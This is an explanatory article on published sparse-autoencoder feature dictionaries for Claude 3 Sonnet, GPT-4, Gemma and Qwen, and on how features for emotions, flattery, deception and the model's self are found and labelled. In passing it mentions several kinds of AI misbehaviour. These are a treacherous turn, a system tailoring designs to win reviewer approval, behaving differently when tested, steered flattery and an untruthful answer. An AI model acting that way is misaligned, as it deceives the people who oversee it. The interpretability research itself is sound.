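# Features for emotions, social behaviour and the model itself in published dictionaries of large language models

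## How a feature dictionary is made and which ones have been published

A feature dictionary is a list of patterns that researchers have extracted from the internal activity of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Each pattern, or feature, tends to appear when the model processes text about a particular thing, such as a bridge in San Francisco, a bug in a computer program or a person's grief. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Since 2024, several AI companies have published dictionaries of large models that outsiders can browse. They include features for sadness, flattery, secrecy, chatbots and questions about the model itself. These dictionaries are the nearest thing to a public record of how a general-purpose model represents people and itself. They are also a possible baseline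 for anyone who wants to build a model that represents little of either.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers (activations) in a series of stages (layers). One running list, the residual stream, passes through the whole model, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. The layers contain neurons, units that each output a single number. The obvious way to study a model is to look at what makes each neuron's number go up.

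Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One neuron in an older image-recognition network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An observer who sees high activity in one can't tell from that alone which of its meanings applies.

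The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. Each combination is a direction in the space of possible activations. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions only need to be almost perpendicular to one another. The small overlaps between them cause some interference, which is tolerable because very few concepts are present in any one stretch of text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) write in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper behind the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, that they are fairly persuaded of the hypothesis but that researchers have not tested it much.

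Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training a model whose neurons have one meaning each, but gave up. A small example shows why. Take a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the example involves no superposition.

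### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and look for the directions afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to decades of work on sparse coding, including 1990s research on how the brain might encode natural images.

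Let **x** be the list of activations for one token. The encoder turns **x** into a strength for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature with strength zero is inactive. The decoder then adds the active features back together. Each feature has a direction **d**ᵢ, and the rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of those directions plus a constant **c**:

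$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible, on average over billions of tokens. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert$$

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

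An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a model represents each token with four numbers, and those for "wept" in "The widow wept" are (3.1, 5.2, 2.0, 0.8). The dictionary has ten features, each with a direction of length one, and the constant is zero. The encoder activates three of the ten features.

| Active feature | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3.0, 4.0, 0, 0) |
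| A woman as the subject | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0) |
| Narration in the past tense | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | 8 | | (3.0, 5.2, 2.2, 0.8) |

The sum misses the original by 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, for a squared error of 0.05. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 4. Another feature pointing exactly along the leftover error could remove that 0.05, but it would need a strength of about 0.22, which would add 0.11 to the penalty, so training leaves it off. The penalty also causes training to push the strengths of good features below their proper values, an effect researchers call shrinkage. For example, lowering "sadness" from 5 to 4.9 raises the error by about 0.02 but cuts the penalty by 0.05.

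Later designs avoid shrinkage by limiting the number of active features, regardless of their strength. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), who studied OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, keep only the *k* strongest features for each token and drop the penalty. Google's dictionaries give each feature its own threshold, set anything below it to zero, and apply a fixed penalty for each feature that remains.

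Nobody gives the autoencoder a list of concepts to find, and none of these losses includes a term for sadness, women or grammar. This is the main reason to take its features seriously as evidence. If a feature tracks grief, it does so because that direction helped to rebuild the model's activations using few active features. The loss also does not reward meaning, so a feature that no human can understand is as good as any other if it helps the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues call their objective a proxy for what they want.

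Features seem to be a better unit of analysis than neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared features in their smallest dictionary with neurons in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features they checked, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the autoencoder had not simply rediscovered neurons. They also had a language model explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict each one's activity on text it had not seen. The features were clearly more interpretable on this test. On a typical token, fewer than 300 of the millions of features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

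Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and that size affects what they find. A single "San Francisco" feature in the dictionary of about 1 million features corresponds to two features in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34-million-feature dictionary. A count of "features about sadness" therefore reflects the dictionary at least as much as the model.

### From a feature to a catalogue entry

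At this stage a feature is only a direction and a number. Templeton and colleagues identify theirs with codes such as 34M/31164353, which give the dictionary's size and then the feature's position in it. To find out what a feature is about, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the encoder and record where the feature activates and how strongly.

The main part of an entry is the set of texts on which the feature is most active. For feature 34M/31164353, nearly all of these texts mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The top texts can give too narrow an idea of a feature because they show it only at its most extreme, so Templeton and colleagues also divide the range between zero and the maximum activation into equal bands and draw random texts from each. At lower activations, the same feature responds to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Another feature,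 1M/3, has top texts about tunnels, ferries and railway lines, but it is also weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents a set of dictionaries for models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the standard procedure. Researchers collect texts that activate a feature strongly and ask a stronger language model to describe briefly what they share. A model can then score the description, either by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text or by grading how well activating texts fit it. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude model of the time, grade roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, and the strongest activations all fitted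 their labels well.

A label that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" scores highly on an earlier automated test, because the score depends mostly on whether the explanation covers the feature's real activations and much less on whether it also predicts false ones. The same kind of mistake is harder to spot in a label such as "loneliness" or "AI assistant", because the label can't be checked against a short string of words.

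The choice of text also matters. Templeton and colleagues took their example texts from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public research collections made largely of web pages and other existing writing. Neither these examples nor the autoencoders' training text included conversations in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format people normally use with Claude. If the model has a feature that is active mainly in that format, its catalogue entry will show the closest available text instead, perhaps an interview transcript or a scene from a film. Templeton and colleagues warn about this problem, which matters for any feature that might concern the assistant.

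### The main releases

Anthropic published the dictionaries for its model Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. A preprint followed in May 2026, so a citation with the later date refers to the same experiments. In June 2024 OpenAI announced a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) shows a few of these features, including one for people and things being flawed, and links to a public viewer.

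In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google trained and released more than 400 autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The autoencoders have over 30 million features in total, and the researchers estimate that training them took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did the same for the next family, Gemma 3, and also covered the chat version of every model. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of activations.

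| Model and date of dictionary | Base or chat | Layers covered | Features per dictionary | Text used for training | Who chose the features shown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | Chat | Middle layer only | About 1M, 4M and 34M (about 12M of the last alive) | Similar to parts of Claude's pretraining text; no chat transcripts | The authors, by hand | Templeton and colleagues |
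| GPT-4, June 2024 | Described as "GPT-4 itself" | One, five-sixths of the way through | 16M | 40 billion tokens, in stretches of 64 | OpenAI picked samples; a public viewer shows more | Gao and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B), 2024 | Mostly base; chat for 9B | All for 2B and 9B base; three each for 27B and 9B chat | About 16,000 to 1M | Same kind as Gemma 1's pretraining text, except for the chat model | Nobody; full release | Lieberum and colleagues |
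| Gemma 3 (270M to 27B), December 2025 | Both | All; the largest dictionaries at four layers | About 16,000 to 1M | Same kind as Gemma 3's pretraining text; for chat models, user prompts with Gemma's replies | Nobody; full release | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (seven models), 2026 | Base for six, chat for one | All | About 32,000 to 128,000 | In-house pretraining text | Nobody; full release, with a few worked cases | *Qwen-Scope* |

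In the model names, 2B means 2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A base model has learned only to continue text, and a chat model is a base model trained further to answer as an assistant. This difference matters most for features about the model itself, because a base model has no settled assistant character to represent. McDougall and colleagues made their chat dictionaries by training the base-model dictionaries further on the chat models' replies to real users' prompts, so the two sets of dictionaries can be compared feature by feature.

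The column on who chose the features deserves the most attention. The Claude publication is a hand-picked survey. The researchers say their dictionaries hold too many features to inspect exhaustively, so they looked for ones that interested them. Usually they gave the model a prompt on a topic and examined the features that became most active. To screen out features for punctuation or sentence structure, they compared several prompts on the topic with others that lacked it. They also looked at the geometric neighbours of features they had already found, and at features with a large estimated effect on the model's next word. They say the resulting categories illustrate what the dictionaries contain and are not meant to be complete. They checked the features they displayed carefully, by reading the examples and in many cases by steering, which means forcing a feature's value up or down while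 the model runs. But because they were searching for particular features, the survey can show only that a feature for flattery exists, not how common such features are.

Anyone can download every Gemma Scope dictionary, and Neuronpedia, a public website, displays the features with example texts and machine-written labels. An outsider can draw a random sample, search all the labels for a word such as "grief", or run new text through the model and see which features respond. However, probably few people, if any, have read a given entry, and its label may be wrong. Bulk releases like this are still more useful for comparing models, because outsiders can check the labels against new text. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this with Claude 3 Sonnet, which is proprietary.

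Developers have since replaced all the models in the 2024 releases with newer ones. On its *Gemma Scope* page, Google now directs users to the Gemma 3 tools and keeps the originals for people who still work on Gemma 2. The old dictionaries do not carry over to the newer models because each was made for a particular place in a particular model. The Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 catalogues give a detailed picture of what large models contained in 2024, and their more capable successors probably represent people in at least as much detail.

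### Restricted models

A restricted model is one whose makers have trained or filtered it to know a single domain, such as chemistry, and little about humans or itself. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make the case for leaving humans out. They imagine an advanced AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city and supports the design with arguments that its human reviewers find convincing. The reviewers' approval is reasonably independent evidence that the design is good if the system has no model of humans. A system with such a model may have fitted its design to what humans approve of, at the expense of good transit, which makes their approval much weaker evidence. Self-knowledge raises a related worry, because a system that can recognise a test of itself can behave differently during the test. Kumar and Garrabrant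 concede that human models are hard to keep out, because even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who set them. A developer who has removed human subjects from the training text therefore cannot assume that the model represents nothing about people. One way to check is to build a dictionary for the model and compare the features with those of an ordinary model.

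## Catalogue entries for emotions, flattery, secrecy and other people

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contain features for sadness, solitude, divided feelings, flattery, secrecy and betrayal, as well as for particular famous people. For most of these features, Templeton and colleagues print a short title and five snippets of text, chosen from the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly. The snippets are evidence of what the model detects when it reads. They don't show whether a feature also affects what the model writes, which researchers test by steering.

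Most of the snippets on human subjects look like lines from films and television, and many of the rest are comments from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The people in them are therefore mostly fictional characters or people arguing online. The snippets are also extreme cases, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge.

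### Sadness, solitude and inner conflict

The snippets for the sadness feature, 1M/781220, include a woman mourning her husband, a boy who is crying and a child whom an onlooker calls forgotten. Another is an explanation that a drop of water under the eye in a picture means the face is crying. Only one of the five contains the word "sad", so the feature seems to respond to the idea and not just the word. In all five, somebody observes another person's sadness, so the snippets don't show whether the feature is just as active when speakers describe their own.

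Templeton and colleagues found this feature while studying a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to say how he feels. This feature and 1M/22623, a feature for the need or desire to be alone, mattered most to the answer "sad". The snippets for 1M/22623 are remarks such as "I just need space to think", made either by the person who wants to be alone or by someone speaking for them. Three of the five do not use the word "alone".

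A different feature in the same dictionary, 1M/594453, responds to the word "alone" itself. One of its snippets is a lyric about sitting alone at home and crying, and another is about feeling at home when alone with someone. These situations have little in common besides the word. The model therefore has one feature for the word and another for the wish for solitude, however a person expresses it. This is good evidence that the model represents a state of mind as well as the vocabulary that goes with it.

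The examples for the inner conflict feature, 1M/284095, are milder. One writer has mixed feelings about arbitration clauses, another about a lawsuit involving Apple, and a third wonders what a well-known investor will do about a political dilemma. All five snippets name the state with "conflicted", "torn" or "quandary", so they don't show whether the feature would respond to a dilemma that nobody describes as one, such as a character choosing between a sick parent and a job abroad. Templeton and colleagues also found the feature active just before the model gave a user an untruthful answer, so it is not confined to text that other people wrote.

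The features closest to inner conflict give a better idea of its range. Every feature is a direction, so the angle between two features measures how similar they are. Researchers usually report the cosine of that angle:

$$\cos\theta_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert}$$

The cosine of two features is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the invented example of the weeping widow, "sadness" was (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and "a woman as the subject" was (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), so their cosine is 0.48. "Narration in the past tense" was (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), so its cosine with "sadness" is 0.

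Templeton and colleagues used this measure to map the neighbours of several features across all three dictionaries. The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further out, and a French wine region and the Isle of Skye are further still. Near the inner conflict feature, one area covers balancing trade-offs, and the area next to it covers opposing principles and legal disputes. Emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are some distance away. Anthropic's summary for general readers also lists relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22" as neighbours of inner conflict.

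The loss does not reward this arrangement either, so it probably reflects the model's own activations. Anthropic takes it as a sign that the model organises concepts at least somewhat as people do. Features near inner conflict do not separate cleanly, however, whereas those near immunology (1M/533737) form distinct clusters for particular diseases, weakened immune systems, laboratory techniques and even legal immunity. There seems to be no clear boundary between features for a person's feeling of being torn and features for impersonal kinds of conflict. A model trained only on engineering texts might have features for trade-offs and inconsistencies but not for guilt.

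### Empathy and flattery

Feature 34M/19922975 is titled "Empathy / 'yeah me too'", and the second half is more accurate. In its snippets, speakers claim to have something in common with someone else, such as being an orphan, drinking, having braces, being Jewish or never having met their parents, but none of them comforts anyone. Templeton and colleagues discuss the feature under sycophancy and list it in their appendix under deception and social manipulation. Both headings reflect what the researchers were looking for. An orphan who tells another orphan that he is one too, for example, is not obviously flattering or manipulating anyone.

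The entry for sycophantic praise, 1M/847723, is worth going through in full because it is so easy to misread. Its five snippets contain the following:

- Somebody declares that a man is handsome, elegant, strong and powerful.
- A speaker thanks a man and calls him generous and gracious.
- Somebody toasts Nero as the greatest and most popular of emperors.
- A servant tells his master, "Your wisdom is unquestionable."
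- An underling calls his superior "your Czarness".

The praise is extravagant in every snippet, and in three of them someone grovels to a ruler or master. Most of the snippets seem to be comedy. In the first, the speaker talks about the man rather than to him, so the feature does not require direct address. "Sycophantic praise" is a reasonable title, but "comically exaggerated praise" would fit just as well. An understated compliment made for personal gain, or lavish but sincere praise such as a wedding toast, would help decide between the two titles, but the snippets include no clear case of either.

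An automated score would not decide between the two titles either. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and the five snippets would probably score 3 under both titles.

Taking the entry as proof that Claude flatters its users would be a more serious misreading. The snippets are lines that human writers gave to their characters, and the feature was active when Claude read them. Even a model that never flattered anyone would benefit from such a feature, because it must recognise that a character is a courtier to predict his next line. Anthropic says in its summary that the feature means only that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be. Forcing the feature to a high value does make Claude flatter people, but this doesn't show that the feature causes flattery in ordinary use.

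The philosopher David Chalmers uses this feature to distinguish concepts from dispositions. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Having the concept means being able to think of something as flattery, while having the disposition means tending to flatter. For example, a junior employee may flatter the boss out of habit and never think of it as flattery. The reverse is also possible, since a satirist may understand flattery perfectly but never practise it. Chalmers considers sycophancy more of a disposition or character trait than a concept, which is one of his reasons for preferring the neutral word "feature".

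However, Chalmers describes the feature as active when the model is being sycophantic, while the published snippets show it active when the model reads other people's flattery, as a concept of flattery would be. The distinction between concepts and dispositions is sound, but judging by the snippets, he misclassifies this feature as a disposition. Evidence of a disposition would have to come from the model's own replies, for example if it praised users' weak essays more than they deserved.

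Chalmers also explains why a list of active features doesn't establish what the model is representing. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An active flattery feature is equally compatible with "this character is a flatterer", "flatter the user" and "do not flatter the user". According to Chalmers, most theories of what an internal state represents rely on both what the state correlates with and what effects it has. Catalogue entries provide evidence only of the correlation.

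Sarcastic praise has its own feature, 34M/19415708. In one snippet, somebody tells a Hacker News commenter that their massive intellect is wasted on the site. In another, a character says someone's brain is so big it sticks out of their ears. All five snippets mock somebody's intelligence, so the feature may be narrower than its title suggests. Sarcasm about a person's looks or cooking might not activate it.

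The flattery and mockery features come from different dictionaries, so we can't conclude from them that the model keeps flattery and mockery apart. The flattery feature belongs to the dictionary of 1 million features, and Templeton and colleagues do not report how it responds to the sarcastic snippets. If it is active on those too, it is a general feature for over-the-top praise, and only the larger dictionary has a separate feature for the sarcastic kind.

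### Secrecy, manipulation and betrayal

Four features with sinister titles have surprisingly ordinary examples.

| Feature | Title in the paper | What the five snippets are about |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/268551 | Secrecy or discreetness | Covert operations; a good deed that nobody needs to know about; keeping bloodshed out of sight to protect a school's name; an anonymous gift to a synagogue; secret laws |
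| 34M/21750411 | Influence / manipulation | Staying on a boss's radar; getting inside people's heads; saying anything to win favour; reaching a man's heart through his stomach; getting back on a chief's good side |
| 34M/24580545 | Biding time / hiding strength | A man who keeps quiet for nearly ten years; an army too weak to fight back yet; fighters waiting to locate a signal; an avenger waiting for the right moment; a dying man's advice to be patient |
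| 34M/29589962 | Treacherous turns | A company that changes its behaviour after a takeover; a platform that adds adverts once it is dominant; a prosecutor who need not keep a promise after a confession; a project that has outgrown its volunteers; a woman who might leave once things go her way |

The snippets for biding time match their title best, since all of them describe someone waiting, usually with a grievance. Those for secrecy cover anything people keep hidden, including an act of charity, so the feature is not specifically about lying. Most of the snippets for manipulation are about ingratiating oneself with a boss or a husband. "Influence" describes them better, and the feature would probably be active on a lot of harmless career advice.

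The title "treacherous turns" needs the most care, because in AI safety a treacherous turn is a scenario in which an AI system cooperates with people until it is powerful enough not to. The snippets are about companies, a prosecutor and an unreliable partner, and none mentions AI. The plainer description in the paper's appendix, "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", fits them much better. The feature might well be active on a story about an AI system turning on its makers, since that would fit the same pattern, but the model could have learned the pattern entirely from text about human behaviour.

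The appendix also lists features that the paper never discusses, each with a one-line description written mostly by Claude. One of these, feature 1M/671917, covers betrayal, including double-crossing and friends who turn on each other. Nearby features cover traps, political revolution and villains' plots to take over the world. Templeton and colleagues file them all under "Power-seeking behavior", but this heading reflects the purpose of the list more than the content of the features, since friends can betray each other without wanting power.

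The list headed "Deception and social manipulation" has ten entries:

| Subject | Features |
|---|---|
| Acts of deception | Tricking people (34M/25989927); being the one who is tricked (34M/31338952); misleading the public (34M/20985499); lying about what one has done (34M/23320237) |
| Hidden intentions | Befriending someone for an ulterior motive (34M/25694321); seeming harmless while being dangerous (1M/705666); biding time (34M/24580545); revealing one's true goals (34M/29589962) |
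| Other | Claiming a shared experience (34M/19922975); expressing an opinion (34M/12576250) |

Separate features for the deceiver and the deceived suggest that the model represents who is doing what to whom in fair detail. This evidence is only suggestive, because the paper describes these features without showing snippets, and a large dictionary can split one concept into several features that differ only slightly. The feature for expressing an opinion has no obvious connection with deception. A count of ten deception features would be too high by at least two.

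The five entries under "Situational awareness" are even easier to misunderstand. In AI safety, the term usually means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as the fact that it is a language model or that somebody is testing it. None of the five descriptions refers to this. One feature is for realising that a situation is not what it seemed (1M/589858), one is for suddenly feeling uneasy (1M/741533), two are for spying on people or watching them in secret (1M/858124 and 1M/154372), and one is for understanding a double meaning (1M/975730). A model that worked out that it was being tested might use some of these features, but the list is not evidence that Claude does so. Features for chatbots and for the model itself are under separate headings.

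Templeton and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the model's training text included many stories of betrayal and flattery. Predicting such stories requires some grasp of how people deceive each other. The researchers distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. The snippets and descriptions are evidence that the model knows about lies.

### Named people and gender roles

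Templeton and colleagues show features for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, all from the dictionary of 4 million features. These respond to the person's name, descriptions of the person and the relevant history. The snippets for Franklin (4M/1834043) mention her X-ray image, the claim that Watson and Crick stole her research and the question of why she did not receive a Nobel Prize. Those for Thatcher (4M/2123312) include news of her death, a memory of watching her enter Downing Street and a question about why so many working-class people voted for her. Each feature seems to cover the person's whole reputation, including ongoing arguments about them.

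All six people are famous, as one would expect. A dictionary is much more likely to have a feature for a concept that is common in its training text, and hardly any private individuals are. But Templeton and colleagues point out that features can combine, so that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. A model could represent an ordinary person in the same way, perhaps as a nurse who is worried about money and wants to be alone. General features for moods, relationships and occupations therefore matter much more for representing most people than features for particular individuals do.

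The main feature concerning gender, 34M/24442848, is titled "Gender bias awareness". Its snippets are about the balance of men and women in various jobs, such as the roughly ten female nurses for every male nurse in the United States. In one, a writer explains why they might call a dental hygienist "she". The feature seems to respond to discussion of these imbalances. The snippets do not show whether it is also active when a text simply assumes that a nurse is a woman, which would be a more direct sign of bias.

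The appendix also lists features for attitudes to working mothers (34M/1614120), whether women should hold positions of power (34M/3104705), stereotypes of masculine and feminine behaviour (34M/13259199) and women's abilities and achievements (34M/29046097). Three of the four are specifically about women, but the researchers were looking for bias, and public arguments about gender roles are often about women. The model may represent men's roles just as thoroughly in unlisted features.

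### Similar entries for GPT-4 and Gemma

The clearest GPT-4 entry on human nature is a feature that OpenAI describes as "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". In one of its five snippets, a parent reassures a toddler that everybody has terrible days. Two are religious, about people who put their hope in the wrong places and churches that share in human corruption. In another, a programmer says that all software has warts. The last snippet does not fit, because the writer is marvelling at how perfectly the brain presents a visual scene. "Perfect" or a related word occurs in three of the five, including that one, so the feature may be about whether things reach perfection or fall short of it. OpenAI warns that many features are also active on unrelated text and that it has no good way to check its interpretations.

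The way to find such entries for Google's Gemma models is to search Neuronpedia, which covers about 50 million features and similar directions across many models. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) object that exploring a dictionary this way is local and depends on the query. A search for "sadness" finds features for sadness but doesn't show how much of the dictionary is about emotion. A map of 16,384 Gemma features by PAIR, a Google research group, gives some idea of the overall content and shows that many of the features are about programming and code.

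The entries below are for Gemma 2 2B, a small base model with 26 layers. Because it is a base model, any feature for sadness it has must come from ordinary text and not from training as an assistant. Besides labels, each page lists the words that the feature makes more likely to come next. The model chooses its next word by comparing the final residual stream with a vector **u** for every word it knows. The same comparison with a feature's direction gives a score for each word *w*:

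$$s_w = \mathbf{u}_w \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

A high score means the feature would push the model towards that word if later layers left its contribution unchanged. The scores help check the label, because a feature labelled as sadness should favour sad words.

| Layer and feature | Label (and the model that wrote it) | Words with the highest scores | Do the words support the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
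| 1, no. 9735 of 16,384 | "aspects related to emotional responses to social dynamics" (GPT-4o mini) | Full stop, comma, tilde, opening bracket, "lost" | No |
| 2, no. 2137 of 16,384 | "expressions of sadness and related emotions" (GPT-4o mini) | "sad", "saddest", "sadness", "triste", "tragic" | Yes for sadness, less for related emotions |
| 16, no. 1383 of 16,384 | "expressions of sadness and disappointment" (GPT-4o mini); "associated with feeling sorrow" (Gemini 2.0 Flash); "sadness and grief" (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | "sad", "sorrow", "melancholy", a crying-face emoji | Yes for sadness, but not for disappointment |
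| 20, no. 99 of 65,536 | "phrases related to flattery and admiration" and "words that describe relationships and qualities between people" (both GPT-4o mini); "expressing praise and admiration" (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | "praise", "compliment", "admiration" | Yes for praise, but not for flattery |

The two sadness features allow a small comparison between an early layer and a later one. On Neuronpedia, nine of the ten highest-scoring entries for the layer 2 feature are forms of "sad" or of "triste", the French and Spanish equivalent, and the scores fall from 2.75 for "sad" to 1.52 for the tenth entry. The ten entries for the layer 16 feature include "sorrow", "sorrowful", "melancholy" and the emoji, and their scores range only from 0.99 to 0.82. The layer 16 feature is also active more often, on about one token in 800 compared with one in 1,200.

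These figures fit the usual expectation that early layers mostly represent words and middle layers mostly represent ideas, which is why Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude. Part of the difference arises because Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read words in and to score them at the end, so an early feature that only registers the word "sad" will automatically have a high score for "sad". The division between words and ideas is also not absolute, since the middle layer of Claude has a feature for the word "alone" as well as one for wanting solitude.

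Anyone searching for or counting emotion features by label would include the layer 1 feature, but its Neuronpedia page gives little reason to trust the label. The highest-scoring tokens are mostly punctuation, and no score is above 0.56. Its early layer is not enough to explain this, because the sadness feature in layer 2 has a clear list of tokens.

The layer 20 feature appears from its Neuronpedia page to be about praise in general. Nothing on its word list suggests insincerity, and only one of the two labels GPT-4o mini wrote for it mentions flattery. Other entries on praise are just as broad. Neuronpedia labels one at layer 6 as admiration for other people's work, and one at layer 12, from a dictionary of about 1 million features, as enthusiasm or praise "for people or things". Claude's dictionaries, by contrast, have entries for grovelling and for sarcasm.

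Dictionary size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Claude's sycophantic praise feature also comes from a dictionary of about 1 million features. Gemma 2 2B may be too small to draw the distinction, or it may have a suitable feature whose label does not mention flattery. A simple test would be to run the toast to Nero, the sarcastic Hacker News comments and some sincere compliments through Gemma.

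## Catalogue entries for AI assistants and the model's own identity

Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries contain features for robots, chatbots, language models and dangerous AI, and some of these activate when a user asks Claude about itself. That could mean that Claude has a concept of itself, or only that such questions resemble text about AI in its training data.

The dictionaries provide only limited evidence here because Templeton and colleagues trained them without any conversations in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format. The features in the catalogue come from writing about assistants, chatbots and fictional AIs, not from Claude's own replies. If Claude uses some direction only while talking to a user, nothing in training would have pushed the autoencoder to learn it. That direction would end up in the reconstruction error, or the autoencoder would approximate it with its closest existing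 features.

### Features active in ordinary conversations

Several features are active on many kinds of prompts in the conversation format, and Templeton and colleagues show snippets for three of them.

Feature 1M/80091, "Dialogue speakers / assistants", is the most consistently active. In four of its five snippets, a label such as "Host" or "Secretary" introduces a line of speech. The fifth is a narrative passage in which somebody hands something to "the assistant". Nothing in the snippets indicates that any of the speakers is an AI. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the feature is important to Claude's assistant persona, partly because suppressing it made Claude answer more like a human. Judging by the snippets, the feature may simply represent people who speak in turn under a label or job title. "Assistant:" is such a label, so the feature would probably be active in every conversation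 even if it had nothing to do with AI.

The snippets for "Chat bots" (1M/761524) all involve machines. People ask Alexa whether it is happy and whether it loves them, and it answers the question about love with "That's not the kind of thing I am capable of," which Claude could easily say too. Somebody asks Google who made it, and a bot named Olivia responds to a request for help by saying goodbye. The internet evidently contained many transcripts of people asking chatbots about their feelings before Claude was available.

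The last of the three, "Dialogue" (1M/546766), can activate on text that involves neither a machine nor an assistant. One of its snippets is about a job candidate who sits in silence for about 15 seconds and then says "I don't know."

### Asking Claude about itself

To find features that respond to questions about the model in particular, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude four of them:

- "What is it like to be you?"
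- "What's going on in your head?"
- "How are you doing?"
- "How do you feel?"

Each question followed the label "Human:", and the prompt ended with "Assistant:". The researchers looked for the features most strongly active across the set of questions, then discarded any that were also active on "What is the weather today?" in the same format. They list twelve of the remaining features, all from the dictionary of about 1 million. The last column below guesses at an ordinary reason for each feature to be active, since the list gives only one-line descriptions without snippets.

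| Feature | What it responds to | Possible ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/620196 | Saying "I'm fine", or answering positively but insincerely when asked how one is | Two of the questions invite this reply |
| 1M/885402 | Ghosts, souls, angels and other beings without bodies | The questions are about a mind |
| 1M/1040281 | Calling a robot or AI "she", "her" or "his" | The questions treat a machine as a person |
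| 1M/566660 | Androids, cyborgs and other artificial beings | An AI is about to answer |
| 1M/504281 | AI that becomes self-aware, escapes control and threatens humanity | Characters in such stories often ask an AI about its mind |
| 1M/109078 | Being trapped in something such as a bottle or frame | Unclear; perhaps stories of spirits in bottles |
| 1M/194792 | Statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency | A chatbot often answers this way |
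| 1M/626060 | Speakers or writers referring to themselves | The reply will probably contain "I" |
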